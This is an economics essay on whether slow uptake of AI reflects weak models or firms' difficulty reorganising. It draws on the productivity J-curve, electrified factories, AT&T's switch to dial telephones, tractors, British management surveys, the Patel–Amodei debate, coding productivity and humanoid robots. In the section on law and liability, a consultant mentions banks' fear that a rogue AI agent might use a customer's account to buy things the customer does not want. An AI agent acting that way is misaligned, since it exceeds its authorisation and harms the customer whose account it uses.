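AI on its own adds nothing, but it adds five claims a day once the insurer has changed the rule. Economists call two changes complements if each is worth more when the other is in place. Under the new rule, managers have to decide what counts as a small claim and watch for mistakes, and assessors have to learn to make decisions that lawyers used to make. The AI needs claim records in a form it can process. The insurer may also have to rewrite its contracts with repair shops.

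Reluctance to change can look much like an absorption problem from outside. Peck (2026) reports in *AI's anti-change agents* that Anthropic's IPO filing listed "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. But a merely reluctant firm would gain from changing now, and a new boss or a rival could capture that gain. A firm with an absorption problem may be right to wait, because the change would cost more than it brings in or would fail until other changes are in place.

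### The productivity J-curve

Firms pay for a redesign before they benefit from it, and official statistics miss much of what they have paid for. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how this distorts measured productivity. Employees who spend a year rewriting procedures and retraining colleagues produce nothing to sell that year, so the firm looks less productive than it is. Their work creates an asset, much like a machine, but it does not appear on the balance sheet. When the new procedures later raise sales, the firm looks more productive than it is, because nobody counts the asset among its inputs.

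For example, a company spends \$10 million a year on 100 employees, who make goods worth \$10 million. For two years, ten of them work on a redesign and sales fall to \$9 million. From the third year everyone works in the new process, which uses AI, and sales rise to \$11.5 million. The redesign has cost \$2 million in lost sales. If the new process lasts five years, it has to bring in about \$0.5 million a year in extra sales to repay that cost with 8 percent interest.

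The table shows yearly amounts in millions of dollars, and productivity as an index that starts at 100.

| Period | Sales | Uncounted investment | Uncounted cost of using the redesign | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1–2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Years 3–7 | 11.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 115 | 110 |

Measured productivity is sales divided by the \$10 million spent on staff. True productivity adds the uncounted investment to sales and the uncounted cost to spending. True productivity never falls, but measured productivity drops by 10 percent and then overstates the true gain by about half.

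For a whole economy, the error in productivity growth from one new technology is roughly

$$g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{measured}} = m\,s\,(g_I - g_K)$$

where $m$ is the uncounted investment that goes with each dollar of counted investment, $s$ is counted investment as a share of output, $g_I$ is the growth rate of that investment, and $g_K$ is the growth rate of the stock that firms have already built up. Suppose $m$ is 2. If investment is 1 percent of output and grows by 40 percent a year while the stock grows by 20 percent, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points. Later, investment might level off at 3 percent of output while the stock still grows by 10 percent. The statistics then overstate growth by 0.6 points. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

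Nobody records $m$, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If a dollar of computer equipment adds more than a dollar to a company's market value, they attribute much of the difference to the skills and procedures that came with it. By this method, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure, with software accounting for most of the gap. But share prices also reflect investors' hopes, and chip companies' know-how is unlikely to have shrunk as much as their share prices did in the second half of 2026.

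They also asked whether AI could explain why American economic growth slowed from 2.72 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17 percent in 2010–2017. Explaining the slowdown would have required about \$107 billion of uncounted output in 2017. Companies had invested \$26 billion to \$39 billion in AI in 2016, so each dollar would have had to come with another \$2.70 to \$4.10 of uncounted investment. They found this plausible for 2017, but not for earlier years, when companies spent much less on AI.

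The J-curve cannot show that today's weak productivity figures will improve, because in the second year of the example, the company's accounts look the same as those of a company whose redesign will fail.

### Factories laid out for steam

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that raised productivity only after owners redesigned their factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but by 1900 electricity had made little visible difference to business efficiency, according to History News Network. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through belts, so owners stacked the floors around it. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else.

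The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which many factories began to do in the 1920s. This removed the heavy overhead shafts, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work, as the blog post *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* describes. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that electric motors saved energy, but that their main benefit was more output from the same capital and labour. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces the sharp rise in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory. These factories also required different hiring and training, and gave workers more autonomy, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

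Factory owners had a good reason to be slow to switch to electricity. David, as quoted in the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, blamed "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose an owner who has already paid for a steam factory can make a batch of cloth for \$80. A new electric factory would make it for \$60, but the building adds \$30 a batch, so switching would raise the total to \$90. A new business has to pay for a building either way. If a new steam factory adds \$25 a batch, steam costs \$105 and electricity is cheaper. Electric factories therefore spread largely as old ones wore out and new firms opened.

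### Ninety years of telephone operators

Almon Strowger invented the first automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, the largest American company for most of the twentieth century, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied AT&T partly because many of the usual explanations for slow adoption do not apply to it. The company had capital and sophisticated managers, knew automatic switching in detail, and made its own equipment.

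AT&T had difficulty switching to dial telephones because nearly everything else in the business relied on operators. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but they couldn't enter the name on a dial that had only digits. Engineers eventually solved this by putting letters next to the digits. AT&T also needed new handsets, new directories, sometimes new buildings, regulators' approval for new prices, and customers who were willing to dial.

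Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how a cheaper machine can raise a company's costs. Suppose an activity such as billing costs \$1 per call and combines two tasks, the billing itself and switching the call, which other activities also need. A machine saves 10 cents on either task, and using the same method for both, whether people or machines, saves another 15 cents. The activity then costs 85 cents if people do both tasks, 90 cents if only switching is automated, and 65 cents if both are automated. In the model, automating switching alone never pays if the saving from using one method for both tasks is larger than the machine's saving on one task. Automating everything can pay, but the company then has to buy machines for every activity at once.

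When dial service reached cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators there fell by nearly half, while telephone companies employed more clerks and mechanics. Other people had taken over much of the work operators did besides connecting calls.

Organisation explains only part of the 90 years. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no real savings or improvement in service, and it took about another decade for the machines to match operators' speed and accuracy. So poor reliability explains part of the first 30 years. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the other 60 mainly to the size of local markets. A network with $Q$ subscribers has $Q(Q-1)/2$ possible connections, which is about 50 million for 10,000 subscribers and 5 billion for 100,000. Manual switching therefore became very expensive in cities but stayed cheap in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the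 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of places outside the largest 500.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may have weakened its incentive to cut costs. But state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia took 64 and 79 years to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one, so the American delay was not unusual.

### Why farmers kept their horses

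American farmers also adopted the tractor slowly. Only 4 percent of farms had one by 1920, according to *Machina Economica III*, which treats the tractor as an example of a profitable technology that people were slow to take up. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) disagree. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, they found that a simple model in which farmers can switch freely when it is profitable fits the speed of adoption between 1910 and 1960. Tractors kept improving throughout the period, and horses became unprofitable only once wages had risen.

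Suppose that ploughing an acre with horses takes eight hours of work and \$1 of feed, while a tractor takes three hours and \$3 of fuel and machine costs. If farm workers earn 30 cents an hour, horses cost \$3.40 an acre and the tractor costs \$3.90. At 50 cents, horses cost \$5.00 and the tractor \$4.50. The two cost the same at 40 cents. A better tractor that costs \$2 an acre to run would lower the break-even wage to 20 cents.

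Slow adoption is weak evidence that firms struggle to reorganise around AI, since they may be waiting for a better product or for labour to become more expensive. It would be stronger evidence if firms that are good at reorganising adopted AI sooner than similar firms facing the same prices.

### Management and AI in British firms

Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, looked for this in two rounds of a British government survey. They gave each firm a management score between 0 and 1, based on its 2020 answers about how it fixes problems, tracks performance, sets targets, and hires and promotes staff. They then checked which of 1,292 firms were using AI in 2023, comparing firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity. Because the scores date from 2020, AI use in 2023 cannot have caused them.

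A firm that scored 0.1 higher on management practices was about 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. Tracking performance indicators and setting targets mattered most. Among firms with several sites, those that let sites decide on new products were about 5.6 points more likely to use AI. The management score did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and its link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as its link with AI. Coyle and colleagues argue that if the score merely identified good firms, it should have predicted the other technologies too.

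Management has a modest effect on whether firms use AI. About 31 percent of the firms in the sample used AI, and a typical difference in management score changes that share by about four percentage points. Management, productivity and the firms' other characteristics together explain only 2 or 3 percent of the variation in AI use.

The contrast with other technologies is also less clear. At least 70 percent of firms already used specialised software and cloud computing, which left few non-users for comparison, as Coyle and colleagues acknowledge. This problem does not apply to robots, which were about as rare as AI, but British firms may have had other reasons not to buy them. Finding a statistically significant effect for AI but not for robots also does not prove that the two effects differ.

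The researchers excluded the half of firms in the wider survey that said AI did not apply to their business. Some of these may have been badly managed and not noticed how they could use it. Firms that track performance closely might also want AI to monitor staff, which has little to do with being good at reorganising.

In *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, a summary of the study, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) suggest that helping firms build a culture of data-driven decisions may do more for AI adoption than blanket subsidies. That would follow if management were the binding constraint. But the study did not test the effect of subsidies, and it measured only adoption, so it cannot show whether better-managed firms get more out of AI.

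### What companies say stops them

Executives often describe a problem like the insurer's. At a private dinner that Peck attended, one participant had inherited a \$10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had gained. Others thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, said that AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

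The head of a recruitment firm told Peck that some companies are replacing 20 to 30 percent of their executives because those executives cannot make the change. If he is right, part of the problem is reluctance or lack of skill among executives, which new managers could fix fairly quickly.

These remarks are consistent with the survey in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity, but they are weak evidence. Several come from people who sell advice on reorganisation or recruit executives. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, described the need for transformation as a "massive creator of demand" for the firm's services.

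### Law, liability and licences

A firm cannot make every change that AI requires on its own. Hornby told Peck that banks are holding back partly because a rogue AI agent might use a customer's account to buy something the customer does not want, and the bank might have to pay. Better AI would make such purchases rarer, but a bank may still wait until it knows who is liable for those that still happen.

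Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety limits the spread of AI most where errors have serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating insurance risk or the risk that a child will be mistreated. Most still rely on simple methods that are decades old. They think a major reason is that nobody can anticipate every way a complicated model might fail. For example, Epic's sepsis tool performed badly in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether doctors had prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly predicting cases that doctors had already noticed.

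Regulators often enforce such limits. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to remain slow in these areas, and they support regulating new high-risk uses as they appear. But they also find credible the concern that some existing rules are too onerous. Their list does not show how much of the delay comes from safety or regulation. Simple methods may also have survived because they predict almost as well and cost less, in which case they are more like the farmer's horses.

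Radiology illustrates how a rule can limit the gains from a reliable system. Suppose a radiologist spends half her time reading scans, at ten minutes each, and the other half with patients and colleagues. Software can draft a report in seconds, but the law requires a licensed doctor to sign it, and she needs six minutes to check each one properly. She saves 40 percent of her reading time, or 20 percent of her working time. If the software could issue reports on its own, she would save 50 percent of her working time.

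Greater accuracy alone would not close that gap as long as a doctor has to check and sign off every scan. Managers in an ordinary firm can reduce checks as the system improves, but here lawmakers, medical licensing bodies and the hospital's insurer would all have to agree. The requirement may still be worthwhile, since it catches some errors and makes someone responsible for the others.

### New firms built around AI

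Optimists reply that old firms don't have to change if new ones can replace them. A new insurer could let AI assess claims from its first day, with no legal department to bypass or old records to convert. Patel's argument that Amodei should buy far more computing relied partly on the same idea. The history of electric factories gives this idea some support, because electricity made sense for new firms before it made sense for owners whose steam plants still worked.

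How much this speeds up diffusion depends on how fast the new firms grow. If they start with 1 percent of an industry's sales and double their share every year, they will have about a third of the market after five years. If their share grows by 25 percent a year, reaching a third will take more than 15 years.

The telephone industry shows how established companies can resist. Small independent companies used Strowger's switches long before AT&T did, especially in rural areas where staffing a switchboard day and night was hard. But AT&T bought many of its competitors and refused to connect its network to others, and a 1913 settlement with the government left it a regulated monopoly. The independents still helped spread the technology, because AT&T learned from observing their exchanges and from the ones it bought.

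New firms also lack the knowledge that established ones have. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, or unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each organisation. A new insurer would have to learn which claims are suspicious, and pay for its mistakes in the meantime. If its customers are other businesses, they may have to change their own procedures before they can use its service.

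There seems to be little evidence yet that firms built around AI are taking customers from established competitors. They are most likely to do so first in areas such as software or marketing, where a new company needs no licence. A new hospital would need licensed doctors and approved devices, just as existing hospitals do. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, accepts their point that diffusion is slow where safety is critical.

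## Does slow uptake show weak AI or slow firms?

American workers use generative AI for only about 5 percent of their working hours. This may be because AI cannot yet do much more of their work, or because employers have not reorganised the work to let AI do more. The claimed order of bottlenecks depends on which explanation is right. If firms are already the main obstacle, the economy has moved past the reliability stage. If AI still lacks abilities that most jobs need, better management would change little.

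### Patel's comparison with hiring

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, attributes slow uptake to weak AI. He calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for how much the models still cannot do. He argues that firms hire skilled workers all the time, even though employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. Employers still pay more than \$50 trillion a year in wages, the figure Patel used when he put the same argument to Amodei in February 2026.

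He then argues that an AI as capable as a person would be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and its copies could share what they learned. A firm that had tested one copy would know what to expect from the next.

Patel concludes that if such an AI existed, firms would be willing to spend trillions of dollars a year on it. In December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue 10,000 times lower and inferred that the models were nowhere near as capable as office workers. The gap was probably smaller, since OpenAI's annualised revenue alone was about a 2,500th of \$50 trillion, but a factor of 2,500 would support his argument almost as well.

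Patel thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job. A biologist told him that she had recently had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes people useful, which is that they learn such tasks from experience and a few corrections. A model would need one training run for the way her laboratory prepares slides and another for the next small task.

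Patel has also tried to build AI tools for his own podcast. When he asks a model to find the best clips in a transcript, it meets his standard about seven times in ten, or perhaps does a seven-out-of-ten job. He cannot coach it the way he coaches an editor, so he still hires people. This is only one user's experience, but it is some evidence against blaming organisations for slow uptake, because he wanted to use AI and had no procurement department to get past.

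Patel supports his argument with a comparison by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person, could join an economy immediately, as skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants do. Anyone who thinks of AI as a capable newcomer who looks for work and learns it will expect it to spread in years at most, and possibly weeks, rather than the decades they would expect for a new machine. Byrnes doesn't think today's AI is like such a newcomer.

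### What the argument leaves open

Amodei agrees that today's AI is not AGI. He told Patel that if a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, everyone in Washington would know about it. So the two largely agree that current models fall far short of people. But this doesn't show that the models' ability is the binding constraint now, because firms might also be using current models for much less than they could do.

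Suppose AI could do 40 percent of an office's work, but the office is organised to use it for only an eighth of that, so AI does 5 percent. Complete reorganisation would raise AI's share to 40 percent even if AI got no better, while AI that could do all the work would reach 12.5 percent if the office stayed as it was.

Patel would probably reject both numbers. If most tasks depend on knowledge that models cannot pick up, today's AI may be able to do only 6 percent of the work, and firms would gain almost nothing by reorganising. He would also say that the eighth would not stay fixed, because a truly capable AI would work out for itself how to fit into the office, as a good new employee does.

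The revenue gap is also weaker evidence of low AI ability than it looks, because AI prices may be far below what firms would be willing to pay. If competing suppliers sold AI labour at a hundredth of the human wage, replacing all \$50 trillion of work would bring them only \$500 billion a year. But low prices cannot explain most of today's gap, since surveys show that workers still do nearly all of their work without AI.

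### Amodei's reply and the advice to Warsh

Amodei thinks AI will spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. In his view, capability is growing exponentially, and adoption follows on a second fast curve. Individual developers and startups adopt a product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before a large food distributor does. At the large company, lawyers must approve it, security staff must check it, and someone must give everyone access. Executives must justify spending, say, \$50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it.

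In a mid-2025 interview with Stripe co-founder Collison, Amodei described a "huge overhang" between what models could do and what firms did with them. He thought large companies could use AI 100 times more, even with the models of the time. He said chief executives often understood this, but they ran companies of 100,000 people whose expertise was in banking or insurance, not AI.

Amodei sells AI, so he has a reason to blame customers for slow sales. Yet some of his own examples support Patel because they describe failures of the AI rather than the customer. He told Collison that a model could already prepare a tax return but would make too many mistakes. In February 2026 he said that models' inability to use a computer reliably was one obstacle to deployment, even though scores on one test of this skill had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months.

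At a conference in November 2026, economists similarly told Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, that firms rather than technology set the pace of AI adoption. According to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026), they also described AI use as "wide but shallow" and warned that white-collar workers might suffer a "China shock", a reference to the American factory jobs lost to Chinese imports. The agenda on the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) page lists Nick Bloom of Stanford University and Cecilia Rouse, president of the Brookings Institution, on a panel about how AI will reshape the economy.

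Their description of AI use fits the surveys, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Fed staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar pattern. But weak AI and slow firms would both produce wide, shallow use, so the pattern cannot show which is responsible. The Straits Times reported in *US Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'* that much of the conversation at the conference "remained speculative".

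Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helps lead the Fed task force that the conference was meant to inform, blamed regulation more than management. He said that sectors such as health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change" (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). But at the same conference Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, said that AI tools for transcribing appointments saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. If he is right, even a heavily regulated sector can adopt AI quickly when the AI takes notes and a doctor remains responsible for them.

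### Is an AI easier to take on than a person?

Hiring is slower than the comparison with immigrants suggests. Patel himself says that new employees are often not very useful for the first few months, and his video editors take about six months to learn his taste. Many skilled immigrants also have to wait. For example, a foreign-trained doctor usually needs a local licence before treating patients.

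Firms also hire only a few people at a time, mostly into existing jobs. A company with 1,000 employees that hires 50 people a year has not shown that it can absorb 5,000 digital workers. Managers would have to create jobs for those workers, divide up tasks and decide who reports to whom.

A commenter on *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai*, a blog post that criticises economists for treating AGI as ordinary machinery, makes a related objection. The commenter argues that organisations become less efficient as they grow because they need more managers and meetings. The post's author replies that other firms would then enter the market, so output could keep growing through many firms of the best size. That is a good reply for the long run, but in the short run it means waiting for new firms to win customers.

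Patel's point about copies is stronger, at least for large firms. Suppose it costs \$30,000 to train a new employee and \$600,000 to set up an AI for the same role, however many copies the firm uses. The AI is cheaper to take on if the firm needs more than 20 workers in that role, but a firm that needs fewer would do better to hire people. An AI that learned the job by itself would need no expensive setup and would be cheaper for firms of any size, which is why learning on the job matters so much to Patel's argument.

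The comparison also leaves out institutions that already exist for people. A new employee needs passwords and supervision too, but the firm has routines for both, and courts and licensing bodies have procedures for dealing with a person who does harm. For an AI agent, the firm may have to decide for itself which accounts the agent can access, who approves its payments and who is responsible for its mistakes.

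Checking AI's work is also harder, partly because its mistakes are unfamiliar. Amodei expects models to make fewer mistakes than people, but stranger ones. A supervisor who knows that tired clerks skip lines will look for skipped lines and may miss an invented invoice.

Copies of an AI can also all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 clerks has a 1 percent chance of misreading a new rule. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more get it wrong is less than one in a million. If 100 copies of an AI have the same 1 percent chance but always read the rule the same way, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 get it wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but an insurer or regulator would worry much more about the copies. A firm that has tested one copy avoids the risk of an unlucky hire, but any flaw its test missed will be in every copy.

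### Could capable AI remove its own barriers?

Some organisational barriers consist of work that AI could do. Amodei's example is an old program that checks software before release and has to be rewritten before a firm can use a coding agent. The agent can rewrite it, but a person has to tell it to. More capable AI could notice the problem without being told, and could also draft the security review, convert the records and train the staff. For barriers like these, Patel is right that firms are slow partly because AI is weak.

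Other barriers require permission that an AI cannot give itself. A bank's board has to accept the risk, and a legislature has to change the law that requires a doctor's signature. But better AI makes people more willing to agree. Amodei said that many companies found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their usual procurement process and bought it much faster than they had bought plain access to Anthropic's models. Licensing laws, as in radiology, may change much more slowly.

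To that extent, better AI also raises the absorption cap. Slow firms may also be one reason why AI is weak. According to Second Thoughts' summary, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each round of AI progress has to wait until firms have widely deployed the previous one, because developers need feedback from real use. People who expect faster progress reply that developers can improve some abilities, such as writing code, in the laboratory.

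### Software, the hardest case

AI should have its largest effect in software development, because models are good at it, many developers are eager to use them, and little of the work is physical. Amodei thinks developers adopt AI quickly mainly because they are close, socially and technically, to the people who build it. Patel suggested the reason is the code itself, which records in writing much of what a newcomer has to learn and which a model can read in one go. Few other jobs have a similar record.

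AI seems to have increased the amount of code. A study by He and co-authors found that 802 developers merged 2.09 times as much code as at baseline. Merging code means accepting it into a shared project, usually after tests or a colleague's review, so the figure should leave out most discarded drafts. But the amount of useful software may not have doubled, since AI may simply write longer programs. Without a comparison group of similar developers who don't use AI, some of the increase could also be due to other changes, such as a busier season.

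MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Releases are closer than lines of code to what customers receive, but they vary in size, and one large release may be worth more than ten small ones. Download counts exclude programs that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

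The weak-link formula can produce a gap of this size. If coding counts for half of what goes into a release, the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 and the other inputs stay the same, 2.8 times as much coding raises releases by 30 percent. The share of one half is a guess, so the match is partly luck.

Executives' own estimates differ even more. Max Levchin, chief executive of the lending company Affirm, told Warsh that AI had made his engineers five times as productive, according to Brown. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models sped up his company's progress by 15 to 20 percent overall, compared with about 5 percent six months earlier. The two can be consistent. If coding takes up a share $c$ of a project's time and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

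$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/k}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned in the interview. If coding takes a fifth of a project's time and becomes five times faster, the whole project goes 19 percent faster. Instant coding would make it only 25 percent faster.

Developers are poor judges of their own gains, however. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, felt more productive with AI but were about 20 percent less productive. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not be fooling itself, because it sees the results every few months when it launches a model. Newer tools may well have reversed that result, but the study is a good reason to distrust Levchin's figure until someone measures his company's output.

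The increase in merged code means that neither the AI's ability to write code nor developers' willingness to use it is the main limit any more. The main limit between writing code and releasing it is probably review, testing or deciding what to build. That could be an absorption problem if companies have kept approval steps they no longer need, or a reliability problem if they need those steps because the code still contains serious errors.

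Once a program is released, people's limited time to try new software may hold back its spread, rather than weak AI or slow firms. If total downloads had stayed the same, 30 percent more releases would have meant 23 percent fewer downloads for each, on average. A shortage of interested users is not one of the four constraints, but it helps to answer Patel's question about why there had been no "renaissance of software" by early 2026.

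New companies may be getting further with AI than established ones. Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, told Warsh that the number of new businesses starting on Stripe each week had doubled in a year, though this figure doesn't show how much they sell or how many will survive. Brown also reports that startups are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs on its own.

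That willingness may come from the lower cost of errors as well as from flexibility. A bug that would cost a bank millions costs a startup with 50 customers little, so under the checking rule the startup can sensibly let the same unreliable AI work without review. The bank may be slow because the AI is not reliable enough for a bank, rather than because its managers resist change.

### Telling the explanations apart

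Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different things.

| What to look at | If AI lacks ability | If firms are slow to change |
|---|---|---|
| Similar firms using the same model | Similar, small gains | Large, lasting differences |
| The weeks after a much better model appears | Use jumps at most firms | Use barely moves |
| The months between new models | Use levels off | Use keeps rising |
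| Willing one-person businesses | Little use for most tasks | Heavy use |

Comparisons between firms should cover those that use the same model for the same work and lose about as much from an error. Otherwise, a bank that is only being careful will look badly managed. The British study of management practices measured only whether firms used AI. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of output across similar firms using the same model.

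The evidence on whether better models increase AI use is mixed. The share of American workers using generative AI hardly changed while the best AI agents improved greatly on freelance projects. This suggests that AI's ability was not what kept the remaining workers from starting. But OpenAI's reported revenue grew quickly, so better models may have led existing customers to use much more. Comparing individual firms' weekly spending before and after a model release would show this more clearly, if prices stayed the same and the supplier did not launch another product that day.

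The best test would be an experiment that varies the model and the way work is organised separately. A company with 40 similar branches could give ten a better model, help ten reorganise, do both in ten and leave ten alone. If the better model alone raised output, AI's ability was a bottleneck, and if reorganising alone did, the company's ability to absorb AI was. If output rose only in the branches that got both, the two are complements, and neither Patel's explanation nor that of the economists who advised Warsh would be complete.

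## Physical constraints: robots, factories and manual work

A firm with an excellent AI model and a well-run office still needs people to lay cables, stock shelves and clean the building. AI can do such work only through machines, which are far less advanced than the models.

### How much work is physical

Jones and Tonetti assume that remote workers could do tasks worth a third of American GDP. Labour earns about 65 percent of GDP, so if people now do all of those tasks, the remaining 32 percent of GDP pays for work that people have to do on site. That is roughly half of all pay, and probably more than half of all working hours, because jobs such as cleaning and caring pay less than most office jobs.

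The estimate is crude because the third is an assumption. It also includes everyone who has to be present, such as teachers and judges, whose work requires little strength or dexterity.

The weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.3 implies that unlimited remote work and unlimited physical labour together would raise output by about 57 percent, compared with 18 percent for remote work alone. Machines, buildings and land would then limit output, and robots could build more machines and buildings.

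### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does a huge amount of this work without people noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

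Training data are another reason. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the organisation Forethought, points out that office workers leave documents and messages that a model can learn from, while recording physical work is expensive.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, found that robots already deliver food, inspect underwater cables and haul ore for paying customers, while most household and assembly work is still in the laboratory. Handling objects takes more precision than moving around. For example, a robot that is 10 centimetres off course can still cross a room but cannot pick up a glass. Warehouse robots do handle objects reliably, because the owner can design the warehouse around them, which is not possible in a customer's kitchen.

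Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects the paradox to matter less once AI can do every remote job. He argues that such an AI could operate a robot, because remote jobs like animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. If he is right, physical constraints would ease soon after AI could do every office task. But he thinks current systems are not close to doing every remote job, so his argument has little bearing on the robots that firms can buy now.

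### Control, hardware and factories

Letting a person steer a robot is one way to tell whether the problem is control or hardware. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through them. Binder concludes that hardware is not the bottleneck, but these examples show only that machines can do skilled work under good control, not that they can do it as fast or as cheaply as a person, or for years without repairs.

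Current humanoid robots do not meet that standard. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, admitted its Walker S2 is only 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human worker. A person has to change the robot's hands between tasks, and its joints and power supply need improvement before it can work continuously.

A slow robot can make up for its speed by working longer hours. At 40 percent of human speed, a robot working 20 hours a day does as much as a person in an eight-hour shift. At 10 percent, it does only a quarter as much. The extra hours help less on an assembly line, because a slow robot holds up everyone after it.

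Rivière and Denain consider control the larger problem, especially transfer, which is the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. A robot that can open one lock may fail at the next. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, measured how much transfer depends on varied training data by leaving some of the data out. Its π0.5 model followed instructions 94 percent of the time in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 33 percent for a version trained without data from robots in many other homes.

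Even a perfect robot would take time to spread, because factories must be built to make it and it must be set up in each workplace. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, needed about four months to get its first workstation running at one factory and one to two weeks for each copy, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Copying is quick when the next station is nearly identical, but a robot used by a builder who renovates a different house every month would need the slow first setup each time.

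### A test in thirty strange homes

In September 2026 the Californian robot maker Figure published a demanding test of whether robots can work in unfamiliar places. Its Helix 2.5 model controlled humanoid robots in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, using objects that were not in the training data for those tasks. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that a partly finished task counted as a failure, as did any run in which a person stepped in for safety.

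Robots running a model pretrained on videos of people doing everyday things succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56 percent), according to Леви's Russian newspaper column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. An otherwise identical model without this pretraining succeeded in about 9 percent.

To tidy a room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket. If it completed 56 percent of these runs and its errors were independent, it handled about 96 percent of the toys correctly. But a family needs the whole room tidied, and someone would still have to finish the job after nearly half the runs. Figure ran the test itself, and nobody seems to have repeated it independently.

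More data could improve the result quickly. Figure collects about 35 minutes of new video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, through a phone app and wearable cameras. Physical Intelligence, by comparison, had about 400 hours of data from the type of mobile robot that it tested. Video is not equivalent to robot data, however, because footage of a person folding a towel does not record how hard the fingers press or which motor commands would reproduce the movement.

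### Demonstrations and paid work

Factories worldwide already had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 in 2025, including 354,000 in China and fewer than 38,500 in the United States. But most of these machines repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint on every car.

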